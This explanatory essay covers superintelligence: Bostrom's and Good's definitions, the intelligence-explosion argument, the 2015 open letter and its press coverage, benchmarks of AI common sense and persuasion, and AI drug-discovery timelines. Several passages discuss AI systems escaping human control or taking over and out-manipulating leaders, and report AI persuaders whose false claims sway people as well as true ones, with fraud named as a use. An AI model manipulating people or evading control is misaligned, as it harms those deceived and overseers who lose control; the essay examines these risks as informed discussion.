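# Superintelligent machines: the fear of takeover and the hope of ending disease and poverty

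## What is a superintelligent machine, and why does it inspire both hope and fear?

A superintelligent machine is a hypothetical machine that would outdo the best human minds in practically every field, including dealing with people. Writers on the subject mostly describe one of two outcomes. In one, the machines end disease and poverty by doing the scientific and practical work that people have not managed. In the other, people lose control of the machines, with catastrophic results. The same person often describes both. At a 2017 conference in Lisbon, the physicist Stephen Hawking said that success in creating effective artificial intelligence (AI) "could be the biggest event in the history of our civilization. Or the worst" (Detrick, 2017, *Stephen Hawking Isn't Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty or Kill*).

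The hope of ending disease and poverty and the fear of takeover both assume a machine with very great and very general ability. They differ in what the machine would do with that ability.

### What counts as superintelligence

The usual starting point is the definition in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counts wisdom, creativity in science and social skills among those fields. Social skills here means the ability to read, predict, cooperate with and influence other people. They matter because a machine with better social skills than any diplomat or salesman could get people to do things, while one that was brilliant at chemistry but hopeless with people would be a very useful laboratory instrument.

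Bostrom had changed the wording of his definition by the time he published *Superintelligence* (2014). The online *Superintelligence Reading Group* quotes the new version, which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". It drops the earlier list of fields and the explicit comparison with the best brains, and "of interest" leaves readers to decide which domains matter. A machine without social skills fails the older definition, but it fails the newer one only if social skill is a domain of interest, which most readers would say it is. Neither version includes a test or a threshold, so two people can agree on the definition and still disagree about whether a given machine meets it.

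Both versions of the definition exclude machines that outperform people only in narrow domains. A chess program can beat every grandmaster and still be unable to plan a clinical trial or notice that its opponent is upset. As Wilks (2019) pointed out in a lecture critical of Bostrom, the definition needs its "many domains" because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community. They achieve things that no individual could, but they are not single intellects, and they do worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

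Several neighbouring ideas get mixed up with superintelligence.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, including those that require common sense, the everyday knowledge and inference about objects, causes and people that humans use without instruction. A superintelligence would far exceed human abilities. Writers set different thresholds for AGI, so a forecast of its arrival means little without the definition it uses. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) treated human-level AGI as the stage before superintelligence and expected progress from AGI to superintelligence to be much quicker than progress to AGI. He had earlier described an in-between case, "weak superintelligence", meaning a mind with roughly human abilities that runs much faster.

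Bostrom's 1998 definition leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. A machine might predict exactly how a widow will react to a letter without feeling anything itself. Purposeful behaviour does not require feeling either. The British statistician I. J. Good observed in the early 1960s that homing missiles already behaved as if they had motives.

A superintelligence also need not be a humanoid robot or have a body. Bostrom allowed that it could be a digital computer, a network of computers, or even cultured brain tissue. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, did expect robots, but as "low-grade" machines that took orders from people, with their "brains" probably housed in larger machines elsewhere. He expected the larger machines, rather than the robots, to change the world.

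### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The classic argument for expecting machines to go far beyond human ability, rather than stop near it, comes from Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, sets out the argument in three steps.

1. Suppose someone builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
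2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So this machine can design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
3. The improved machine is a better designer still, and the process repeats. Machine ability shoots upward and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid growth in machine ability caused by machines improving their successors. Bostrom's 2009 version starts with a less capable machine, a "seed AI" that is advanced enough and easy enough to modify that it can produce a smarter version of itself. He thought the progress from there to superintelligence might take weeks or even hours.

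The argument depends mostly on the third step, because the first two imply only one better machine, not a fast sequence of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the first redesign takes a year. If each later redesign takes half as long as the one before, any number of them would fit inside two years. If each takes twice as long, because the easy improvements are made first, ten redesigns would take 1,023 years. Bostrom stipulated that each cycle is faster than the one before. He may be right, but that depends on how quickly the designers get better compared with how quickly the problems get harder, which no definition of intelligence can settle.

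Bostrom's 1998 paper gives other good reasons to expect progress past the human level. Faster chips would make the same program run faster, and one machine could copy a skill from another without repeating the training. These reasons are much weaker evidence that this progress would take only weeks.

Good wrote in 1962 that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might run into insuperable problems of organisation, though he thought it "odds on" that intelligence had no such ceiling. He expected an ultraintelligent machine too early, guessing 1978 in that essay and, in his 1965 paper, calling one more probable than not within the twentieth century. These errors are a reason to distrust his sense of how hard the first step would be, but they don't affect his argument, which concerns what happens after such a machine exists.

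Good's work combined hope and fear from the start. His 1962 essay describes medicine making "giant strides every month", followed by overpopulation because disease has gone, and unemployment because of the robots. His 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Soon after, he makes his best-known claim, that such a machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

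The documentary filmmaker James Barrat noted in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who repeat Good's passage tend to drop both the opening sentence and the condition. For example, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, on the quotation site organism.earth, stops at "need ever make". The cut makes Good's promise sound unconditional. It also hides his odd reliance on the machine itself to explain how to control it. The novelist Vernor Vinge objected in *The coming technological singularity*, on The Decoder's site, that such a machine would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good's long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

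### The vocabulary of the fear

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. This is narrower than making AI good for the world, since a well-aligned system used by a criminal would pursue the criminal's aims. Takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparable, permanent loss of humanity's future. Existential risk overlaps with machine takeover, but they are not the same. A takeover might destroy humanity's future without killing anyone, and an engineered plague could be an existential risk even with no machine in charge.

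In a 2009 essay, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could quickly develop medical nanotechnology and "weapons of all kinds", and that it would be very effective at "persuading and manipulating". He called the potential upside "clearly enormous", said that the downside "includes existential risk", and thought the outcome might depend on how people designed the system's goals at the outset. In his 2014 book, he noted that the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans might come to depend on a machine in the same way. The comparison illustrates the stakes, but it doesn't show that humans will lose control. That takes a separate argument about what goals such machines would have.

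Wilks objected that Bostrom called AI socially dangerous without a detailed diagnosis of the field's methods and successes. Joseph Weizenbaum, he noted, had "at least" built ELIZA, the conversation program he warned about in 1976. The complaint is fair when applied to the 1998 and 2009 definitions, which describe what a machine could do but not how anyone would make it do so. But a warning about a technology that does not yet exist will always lack such detail, and people may want the warning before the technology arrives.

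### A film, an article and an open letter

In 2014 Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek brought both outcomes to a mass audience in The Independent. Their article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, was prompted by the Hollywood film *Transcendence*. They wrote that such a film made it tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction, but that doing so could be "our worst mistake in history".

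They are hopeful because everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies that intelligence, but the end of war, disease and poverty "would be high on anyone's list". They think creating such a machine would be the biggest event in human history, but that it might also be the last.

They worried about autonomous weapons in the near term and, in the medium term, about an economy with both great wealth and great dislocation. Looking further ahead, they saw no physical law that would prevent particles from being arranged to compute better than a brain does, and they cited Good on what might follow. They imagined machines "out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders". They wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, while the long-term impact depends on whether anyone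 can control it at all.

The article is more a plea for attention than a demonstration. The absence of a physical law forbidding something makes it possible, but is little evidence of when, or whether, it will happen. The phrase "high on anyone's list" expresses a wish. The more concrete complaint was that little serious research on these questions went on outside four non-profit institutes, one of which was Tegmark's own Future of Life Institute.

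TechRadar covered the article under the headline *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*. The four had mentioned Siri, Apple's voice assistant, only as a recent advance that later ones would probably dwarf.

On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter on the same theme (Galef 2015, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*). The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute 2015), reuses the 2014 sentence about civilisation and intelligence almost word for word. It drops war from the list and now calls the eradication of disease and poverty "not unfathomable".

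That double negative means that a person can imagine an end to disease and poverty, but the signers did not claim that it was likely.

They asked for more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." According to Vice's *Artificial Intelligence Might Not Kill Us After All*, the short-term research topics listed in an attached document included the job market, legal liability, privacy and autonomous weapons. The long-term topics concerned systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks, a prospect described there as worth studying if its probability was "non-negligible". The letter doesn't call for a pause or new laws, and it doesn't use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction".

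Most of the first signers worked in the field. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a launch-day notice from a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. They included Russell, Tom Dietterich (president of the main AI society, AAAI), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and all three founders of DeepMind, the London company that Google had bought. The institute's list of prominent names also includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, leading figures in neural networks, as well as Hawking, Elon Musk and Bostrom. The total later passed 11,000, but it is weak evidence of expert opinion because anyone could sign, as *Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others call for research to avoid dangers* (Griffin, 2015) mentioned at the time, and because people with quite different views of the danger could all support a request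 for research.

The press coverage illustrates framing, which means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out and others recede. The BBC's headline was *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, although the experts wanted more of it. Its story mentioned the hope of eradicating disease and poverty, then quoted Hawking's warning, from an interview the month before, that AI could "spell the end of the human race". Gorey (2015), in *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal to keep AI from ending humanity*, wrote beneath a picture of the Terminator that the institute wanted increased regulation. The opening of CNET's report, preserved in Statt (2015), *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, starts with a "sociopathic supercomputer" and quotes the letter on benefits but leaves out the words about disease and poverty. Griffin's piece was sober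 but appeared beneath an image from the film *I, Robot*. Even the news agency AFP, whose *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) quoted the hopeful sentence in full, used a photograph of a humanoid robot.

Vice, by contrast, remarked on how positive the letter sounded compared with the earlier warnings. These stories are too few to represent the whole press (Galef listed thirteen outlets that covered the letter), but most of them put the danger in the headline or picture and the hope in a quotation further down.

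Freeman, who acted in *Transcendence*, also sat on the institute's scientific advisory board with Hawking and Musk, according to TechCentral.ie's *Science and tech giants warn of perils of AI*.

The institute, which had earlier asked for research, published a statement in 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. More than 134,000 people have signed it.

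## How close are today's systems to human common sense and social skill?

Nobody has yet built the kind of machine that the 2025 statement would prohibit. For decades, researchers thought the missing piece was the everyday knowledge that any adult has about objects and other people. Programs could play chess and prove theorems, but they lacked this knowledge. Today's systems have closed much of that gap, at least where researchers have measured it.

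### McCarthy's trip to the airport

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Programs with Common Sense* (1960) that computers could already solve problems that take a clever person, yet nobody had programmed the simple verbal reasoning that ordinary people do without effort. He proposed a program called the "advice taker", which people could instruct by telling it facts instead of rewriting its code. By his definition, it would have common sense if it could work out on its own enough of what follows directly from what it was told and what it already knew.

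McCarthy's example was a trip to the airport. A man is sitting at his desk and wants to be at the airport. The program has the facts that his desk and car are at home, and that home and the airport are in the same county. It also has general rules, such as that a person can walk between places at home, and can drive between places in the county once he is in the car. From these it deduces that the man can walk to the car and then drive to the airport, so he should start by walking to the car. McCarthy needed 16 premises for this deduction.

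He used general rules because there would be far too many separate facts. A county with 100 places has 4,950 pairs, and nobody remembers for each pair that you can drive between them.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was at the talk, said that the paper belonged in the Journal of Half-Baked Ideas, which I. J. Good had recently proposed. His serious objection was that a machine with millions of facts in memory would need some way to pick out the few that matter for this trip. A taxi might be cheaper, and the right plan depends on when the man has to be at the airport and how fast the car goes. McCarthy answered that the example was only a way to study the reasoning. He thought researchers could easily make the model more complex once they had solved the conceptual difficulties at this simple level.

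Bar-Hillel's doubt held up better than McCarthy's optimism. About 25 years later, in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) looked at expert systems, programs that contain a specialist's knowledge of one field. Many performed impressively, but he thought hardly any had common sense, and that this made them "brittle", or hard to extend beyond the job their designers had in mind.

### The trophy and the suitcase

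In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that was easy to mark. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, tell its history. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the change reverses what a pronoun refers to. The best-known pair is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
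- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the "large" sentence and the suitcase in the "small" one, though the grammar is the same. A reader gets the answer from knowing that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big or the container is too small. A mechanical rule, such as "choose the nearest noun", gets exactly one sentence of each pair right. The organisers planned to pick one sentence of each pair at random, so a program using such a rule would score about 50%, the same as guessing. Levesque also ruled out pairs that word association could solve. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is unsuitable because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

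At a contest in 2016, no program did much better than chance. Large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text, came next. In May 2019 a system by Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had passed 90%.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's main architects, did not think that the winning models had common sense. They concluded that they had been wrong to assume a machine would need common sense to work out the pronoun just because people use it. A model trained on many similar puzzles may apply the fact that small things fit into large ones when it resolves a pronoun, but fail to use that fact for anything else. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of the group in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this narrow task.

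The verdict concerns the systems of that time and doesn't settle what current ones can do, but the point about tests still holds. Kocijan and colleagues suggested larger tasks, such as carrying out a new job from verbal instructions. A prominent 2026 test goes further by giving the machine no instruction except to win.

### Games without rules

That test is ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of small video games that the player has never seen. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can, at most, use five keys and an undo button and click on any cell, and the game waits for each move. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to try things, work out the rules, guess the goal and then reach it, over several levels that build on one another.

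ARC-AGI-3 uses only what psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have insides and outsides, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. It excludes words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". It therefore tests common sense about objects and simple agents, but leaves out nearly everything a person knows about other people.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. For each level, the foundation takes the median number of moves among the people who finished it, divides that by the machine's number, and squares the result. If the median is 10 moves, a machine that needs 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking between moves does not lower the score.

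According to the foundation, humans can solve 100% of the games, but the average person would probably not finish them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished every level. Those who did had not seen the game before and usually finished within minutes.

Among the best systems in March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored only 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3, and the leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

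Both come from the same set of hidden games. The difference lies in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Under the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it gets long.

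Memory mattered more than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support it.

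The Standard harness scores are the right ones for comparing models, and on that harness Astra got 62.7% and Sol got 7.8%. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra got under a different setup, and TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had done so too. The 99.9% is a better guide to what Astra can do when its memory works as OpenAI intended. By either score, the rise since March is very large.

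Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported the harsher view that the record scores rest on heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize's account doesn't fit that view well, since it describes a difference in memory. ARC Prize also found that Astra (at maximum effort, in the Provider Adapter) needed fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected machines to keep needing many more moves than people even when the machines won, and it acknowledged that Astra had not followed that pattern.

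Researchers still disagree about what held the earlier models back. The foundation's paper argued that perception was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when it ran in a harness that researchers had built for such games. The same harness left it at 0% on another game. A later paper, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition: Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* (2026), takes the opposite view. If that is right, the tiny scores in March were partly due to the models' trouble seeing the board, and were weaker evidence about reasoning than they looked.

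At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day say AGI was created around the time of this model. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, doesn't claim that Astra qualifies. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, which much of life lacks.

### Four social abilities

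Social skill is easier to judge as a set of separate abilities, since a con artist who can pass for anyone may be poor at comforting a friend. Researchers have tested at least four of these separately: passing as human in conversation, inferring what others believe, judging emotional situations, and persuading.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment in which judges exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular human character, judges picked it 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Without those instructions, they picked it 36% of the time. Five minutes of typing is not a demanding test, since even ELIZA, Weizenbaum's simple conversation program from the 1960s, fooled judges 23% of the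 time.

Inferring beliefs means keeping track of what another person thinks, even when it is false. A typical question describes someone who puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves, after which someone else moves it, and asks where the owner will look. *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared language models with 1,907 people on several kinds of such questions. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but worse at recognising a faux pas, where a speaker hurts someone without knowing it. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 could often make the right inference but was too cautious to commit to it. Another model, LLaMA2, seemed to beat people at recognising a faux pas, but mostly because it was biased towards one answer. A total score can therefore understate or overstate a model's ability.

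Tests of emotional judgement describe a situation, such as a colleague taking credit for someone's idea, and offer several responses. *Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, against 56% for people. This is good evidence that the models can identify the response that the test designers think best. The tests don't measure whether a model can calm down a furious colleague, which is much harder than picking the right answer from a list.

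Developers have since replaced the models in these three experiments. The evidence on persuasion is more recent and much stronger.

### Persuading people, against professionals

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the main design, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted about it by text with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical chat lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared these changes in rating with the change after a chat about a non-political topic.

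The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat the machines. They held a tournament among 1,154 laypeople and kept the best. They recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the topics and paid them to prepare. They also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The top performer in each group won £1,000.

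| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best laypeople from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters used more facts afterwards, but the gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

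Slowing the AI down worked much better. The debaters took a minute and a half to write each message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well across humans and machines, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

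At human speed, the AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. Its advantage over them seems to have come more from the volume of information than from a better understanding of the other person.

In the last experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more on average than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, though people who have just changed their minds may rate their partner more highly in every way.

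### How much the usual doubts still weigh

A model may have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, during training, and this has probably happened before. The ARC Prize Foundation found that Google's Gemini 3 used the colour code of the earlier ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although the foundation's prompt didn't mention it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept the scored games private and made them unlike the public ones. Memorised answers are therefore an unlikely explanation for Astra's score, although a developer could still train a model on similar games it made itself. Memorisation is a more serious concern for the tests of beliefs and emotions, because versions of the chocolate story are common in psychology textbooks. It is much less of a concern for persuasion tests, which have no answer key because a live person decides the result.

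Most of the evidence on social skill comes from strangers typing to each other for a few minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues partly addressed this limitation in September 2026, when they contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The AI's lead over people therefore outlasted the chat, but most of it faded. The study didn't include experienced negotiators, face-to-face meetings, or friends whose advice the listener already trusts.

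High averages can also hide bad failures. Astra lost more than a third of its best score when it had to rely on its own notes, and the persuasive models varied widely in how many of their claims were true. Live Science reported that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The newest results don't resolve this doubt about hidden failures, which may be the most important one for practical use. Neither puzzle scores nor donation totals measure whether a system knows when to leave something alone, as people with common sense do.

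An old objection is that skilled performance isn't understanding, and what happened to the Winograd test supports it. Astra's notes are some evidence on the other side. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own compact shorthand and used it to plan several moves ahead, as one would expect of a player who had worked out how the game behaves. Whether this counts as understanding is partly a matter of definition, and for many practical purposes the answer makes little difference, for example to someone who has lost money by sending it to a machine that conversed with them.

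### The patient and the fraudster

A clinic's chatbot could persuade a patient to stay on a course of tablets by answering every worry about side effects immediately, at any hour. A fraudster could use a chatbot that replies just as persistently, with as many claims, to get at a pensioner's savings. Hackenburg and colleagues mention scams as one likely use of persuasive AI systems, and they list compliance with public-health policy among the higher-stakes outcomes that still need testing.

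Because the effect fades, it is, if anything, more useful to a fraudster, who needs only one transfer of money, than to a patient, who has to keep taking tablets. Weekly conversations with a chatbot might make up for the fading, but researchers have not yet tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

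## How could such machines reduce disease and poverty, and what stands in the way?

The hope of ending disease rests mostly on machines finding new treatments. A chatbot can persuade a patient to keep taking tablets only if effective tablets exist and the patient can get them. Ending poverty depends more on who gets the goods people already know how to make, and the case that machines would help is weaker there.

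### Amodei's compressed century

The 2015 open letter called an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable". In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, guesses that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

Those years would start once "powerful AI" exists. Amodei defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work alone for weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, each perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This is close to superintelligence as Bostrom defined it.

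Economists ask how much adding more land or labour would increase output. An air force with no spare planes, for example, gains nothing from extra pilots. Amodei asks the same question about intelligence, and thinks biology would gain a great deal from more of it.

He argues that much of the progress in biology comes from very few discoveries, perhaps one major one a year. Most of them are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as gene editing with CRISPR. He thinks a shortage of talent limits their number, for three reasons. First, the same few people often make several of them. Second, many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Third, successful projects are often small and unfashionable, so money alone doesn't explain them.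 Since many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, a huge number of expert machines could pursue them at the same time and make them at least ten times as often.

If he is right, medicine would prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's, and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He says that he did not use a rigorous method to make this list and that its details will almost certainly prove wrong.

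He also accepts many of the sceptics' points. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Sometimes the data don't exist, and a cleverer analyst can't make up for that. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws about clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits also slow progress. For these reasons he is very sceptical that any machine could deliver 100 years of progress in one year.

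The weakest part of the argument is the claim that talent is the main limit. Scientists who make one great discovery tend to get the best laboratories, students and funding, which would help them make another even if they were no cleverer than their rivals. The CRISPR example also relies on hindsight. Biologists have noticed many oddities in bacteria, and it is easy to pick out the important one now that work on it has won a Nobel Prize.

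François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, raises a more general doubt about what extra intelligence can do. Quoted in Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, he compares gains in intelligence to making a ball rounder, since at some point it is "already pretty damn spherical". He allows that machines would still have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory. Amodei could accept this and keep much of his conclusion, because his millions of fast copies would help even if none was much smarter than a good biologist. But neither speed nor numbers would do much to shorten a mouse experiment when the biological process being studied takes six months.

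### What has happened to the deadlines

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also founded Isomorphic Labs, a company that designs drugs with AI. In April 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help end all disease within about a decade. Song's *‘Solve all diseases,’ you say?* reports that by May 2026 he was speaking of "one day solving all disease", with no date. Manton's *Cure all disease* (2026) reports that in August Hassabis announced he would spend more time on Isomorphic and wrote that it was time for AI to "finally cure diseases like cancer".

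The softer wording in May might mean little, since people speak loosely in interviews and keynotes. But Hassabis had also set a more definite deadline, saying that Isomorphic would have drugs in clinical trials by the end of 2025. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported that he had moved it to the end of 2026. A year's delay is ordinary in the drug business and is almost no evidence of whether the drugs will work. It matters for forecasts of speed, though, because it came early in the process, where AI is supposed to help most.

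Hassabis has also told Fortune (2026) that moving drug discovery from the laboratory bench to computer simulation could make it "1,000 times more efficient". He was more cautious on a podcast that the news site Hvylya reported on. He expected a full "drug design engine" in five to ten years, and called the clinical trials that follow, which take a decade or more, the harder challenge. A drug designed by the finished engine would therefore reach patients in 15 to 20 years unless trials got shorter. Earlier versions of the engine could produce useful drugs sooner, but this timeline is hard to reconcile with ending all disease in about ten years.

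Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *Abundant Intelligence* (2025) that AI with 10 gigawatts of computing power could "maybe" work out how to cure cancer. He gave no date. Amodei hasn't changed his forecast of 5 to 10 years for medicine, but that period begins only when powerful AI arrives. In 2024 he thought this could happen as early as 2026. A delay until 2030 wouldn't make his forecast wrong, but people would wait four years longer for the medical advances he predicts.

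Reid (2026), in *Only a Constellation of Stars*, describes 55 years of respected institutions promising to cure everything. None did, though most made real, unglamorous progress. This record is a good reason to discount the promise, but it is weaker evidence about what the technology can do, because none of the earlier institutions had machines that could do research.

### A drug's route to the pharmacy

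A new drug usually starts with a target, often a protein involved in the disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the target does. They test it in cells and animals, then in people, and then ask a regulator for approval.

| Step | What people need to learn | How much AI speeds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Which protein drives the disease? | A lot, where good data exist |
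| Design a molecule | What binds to the target and behaves well in the body? | A lot |
| Test in cells and animals | Is it safe enough to try in people? | Somewhat, by discarding bad candidates early |
| Phase I trial | Do a small number of people tolerate it? | Little |
| Phase II trial | Does it seem to work, and at what dose? | Little |
| Phase III trial | Does it beat placebo or existing treatment in many patients? | Little |
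| Approval | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | Mostly the paperwork |

The best-known advance is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The shape helps chemists see where a drug might attach, and working it out in the laboratory could take years. According to Fortune, AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million shapes, and over 3 million researchers use it. Hassabis won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. AlphaFold learned from a collection of known protein structures that scientists had built over decades. Many other questions in medicine have no such collection, a limit that Amodei concedes. Knowing a protein's shape also doesn't tell researchers whether blocking that protein will help a patient.

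Designing molecules has become faster too. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how two of the company's models designed binders, small proteins that latch on to a target. Across 15 targets, more than 20% of the designs worked, though the rate ranged from 90% on the easiest target to zero on the hardest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10 to 15%, and that such work has historically taken engineers months per target. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins, a step that still takes weeks.

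In clinical trials, the clearest time savings so far are in writing documents. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) reports Anthropic's claim that the drug maker Novo Nordisk cut the time for clinical study documents from more than 10 weeks to 10 minutes. That would save the people who write the documents a lot of time, but ten weeks is only about 2% of a ten-year project.

### Why a tenfold speed-up saves less than a third

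A simple formula gives the time for one drug:

total time = discovery time ÷ speed-up + trial time

Suppose discovering a treatment takes 4 years, including tests in cells and animals, and trials and approval take another 8. Without AI, the total is 12 years. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total is 4 ÷ 10 + 8 = 8.4 years, a saving of 30%. If AI makes discovery a hundred times as fast, the total is 8.04 years, which saves only about four more months.

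The 12-year total is realistic enough, since Buntz gives 10 to 15 years as the typical time to develop a drug. If trials take ten years, as Hassabis suggested, the same tenfold speed-up shortens the whole process from 14 years to 10.4, or by about a quarter.

Amodei's forecast therefore depends on much faster trials as well, and he argues that they are possible. He thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. By his account, regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and he expects drugs that work very well to take about a year from start to finish. With one year of trials instead of 8, the formula gives 1.4 years. That saves 10.6 of the original 12 years, 7 of them through shorter trials.

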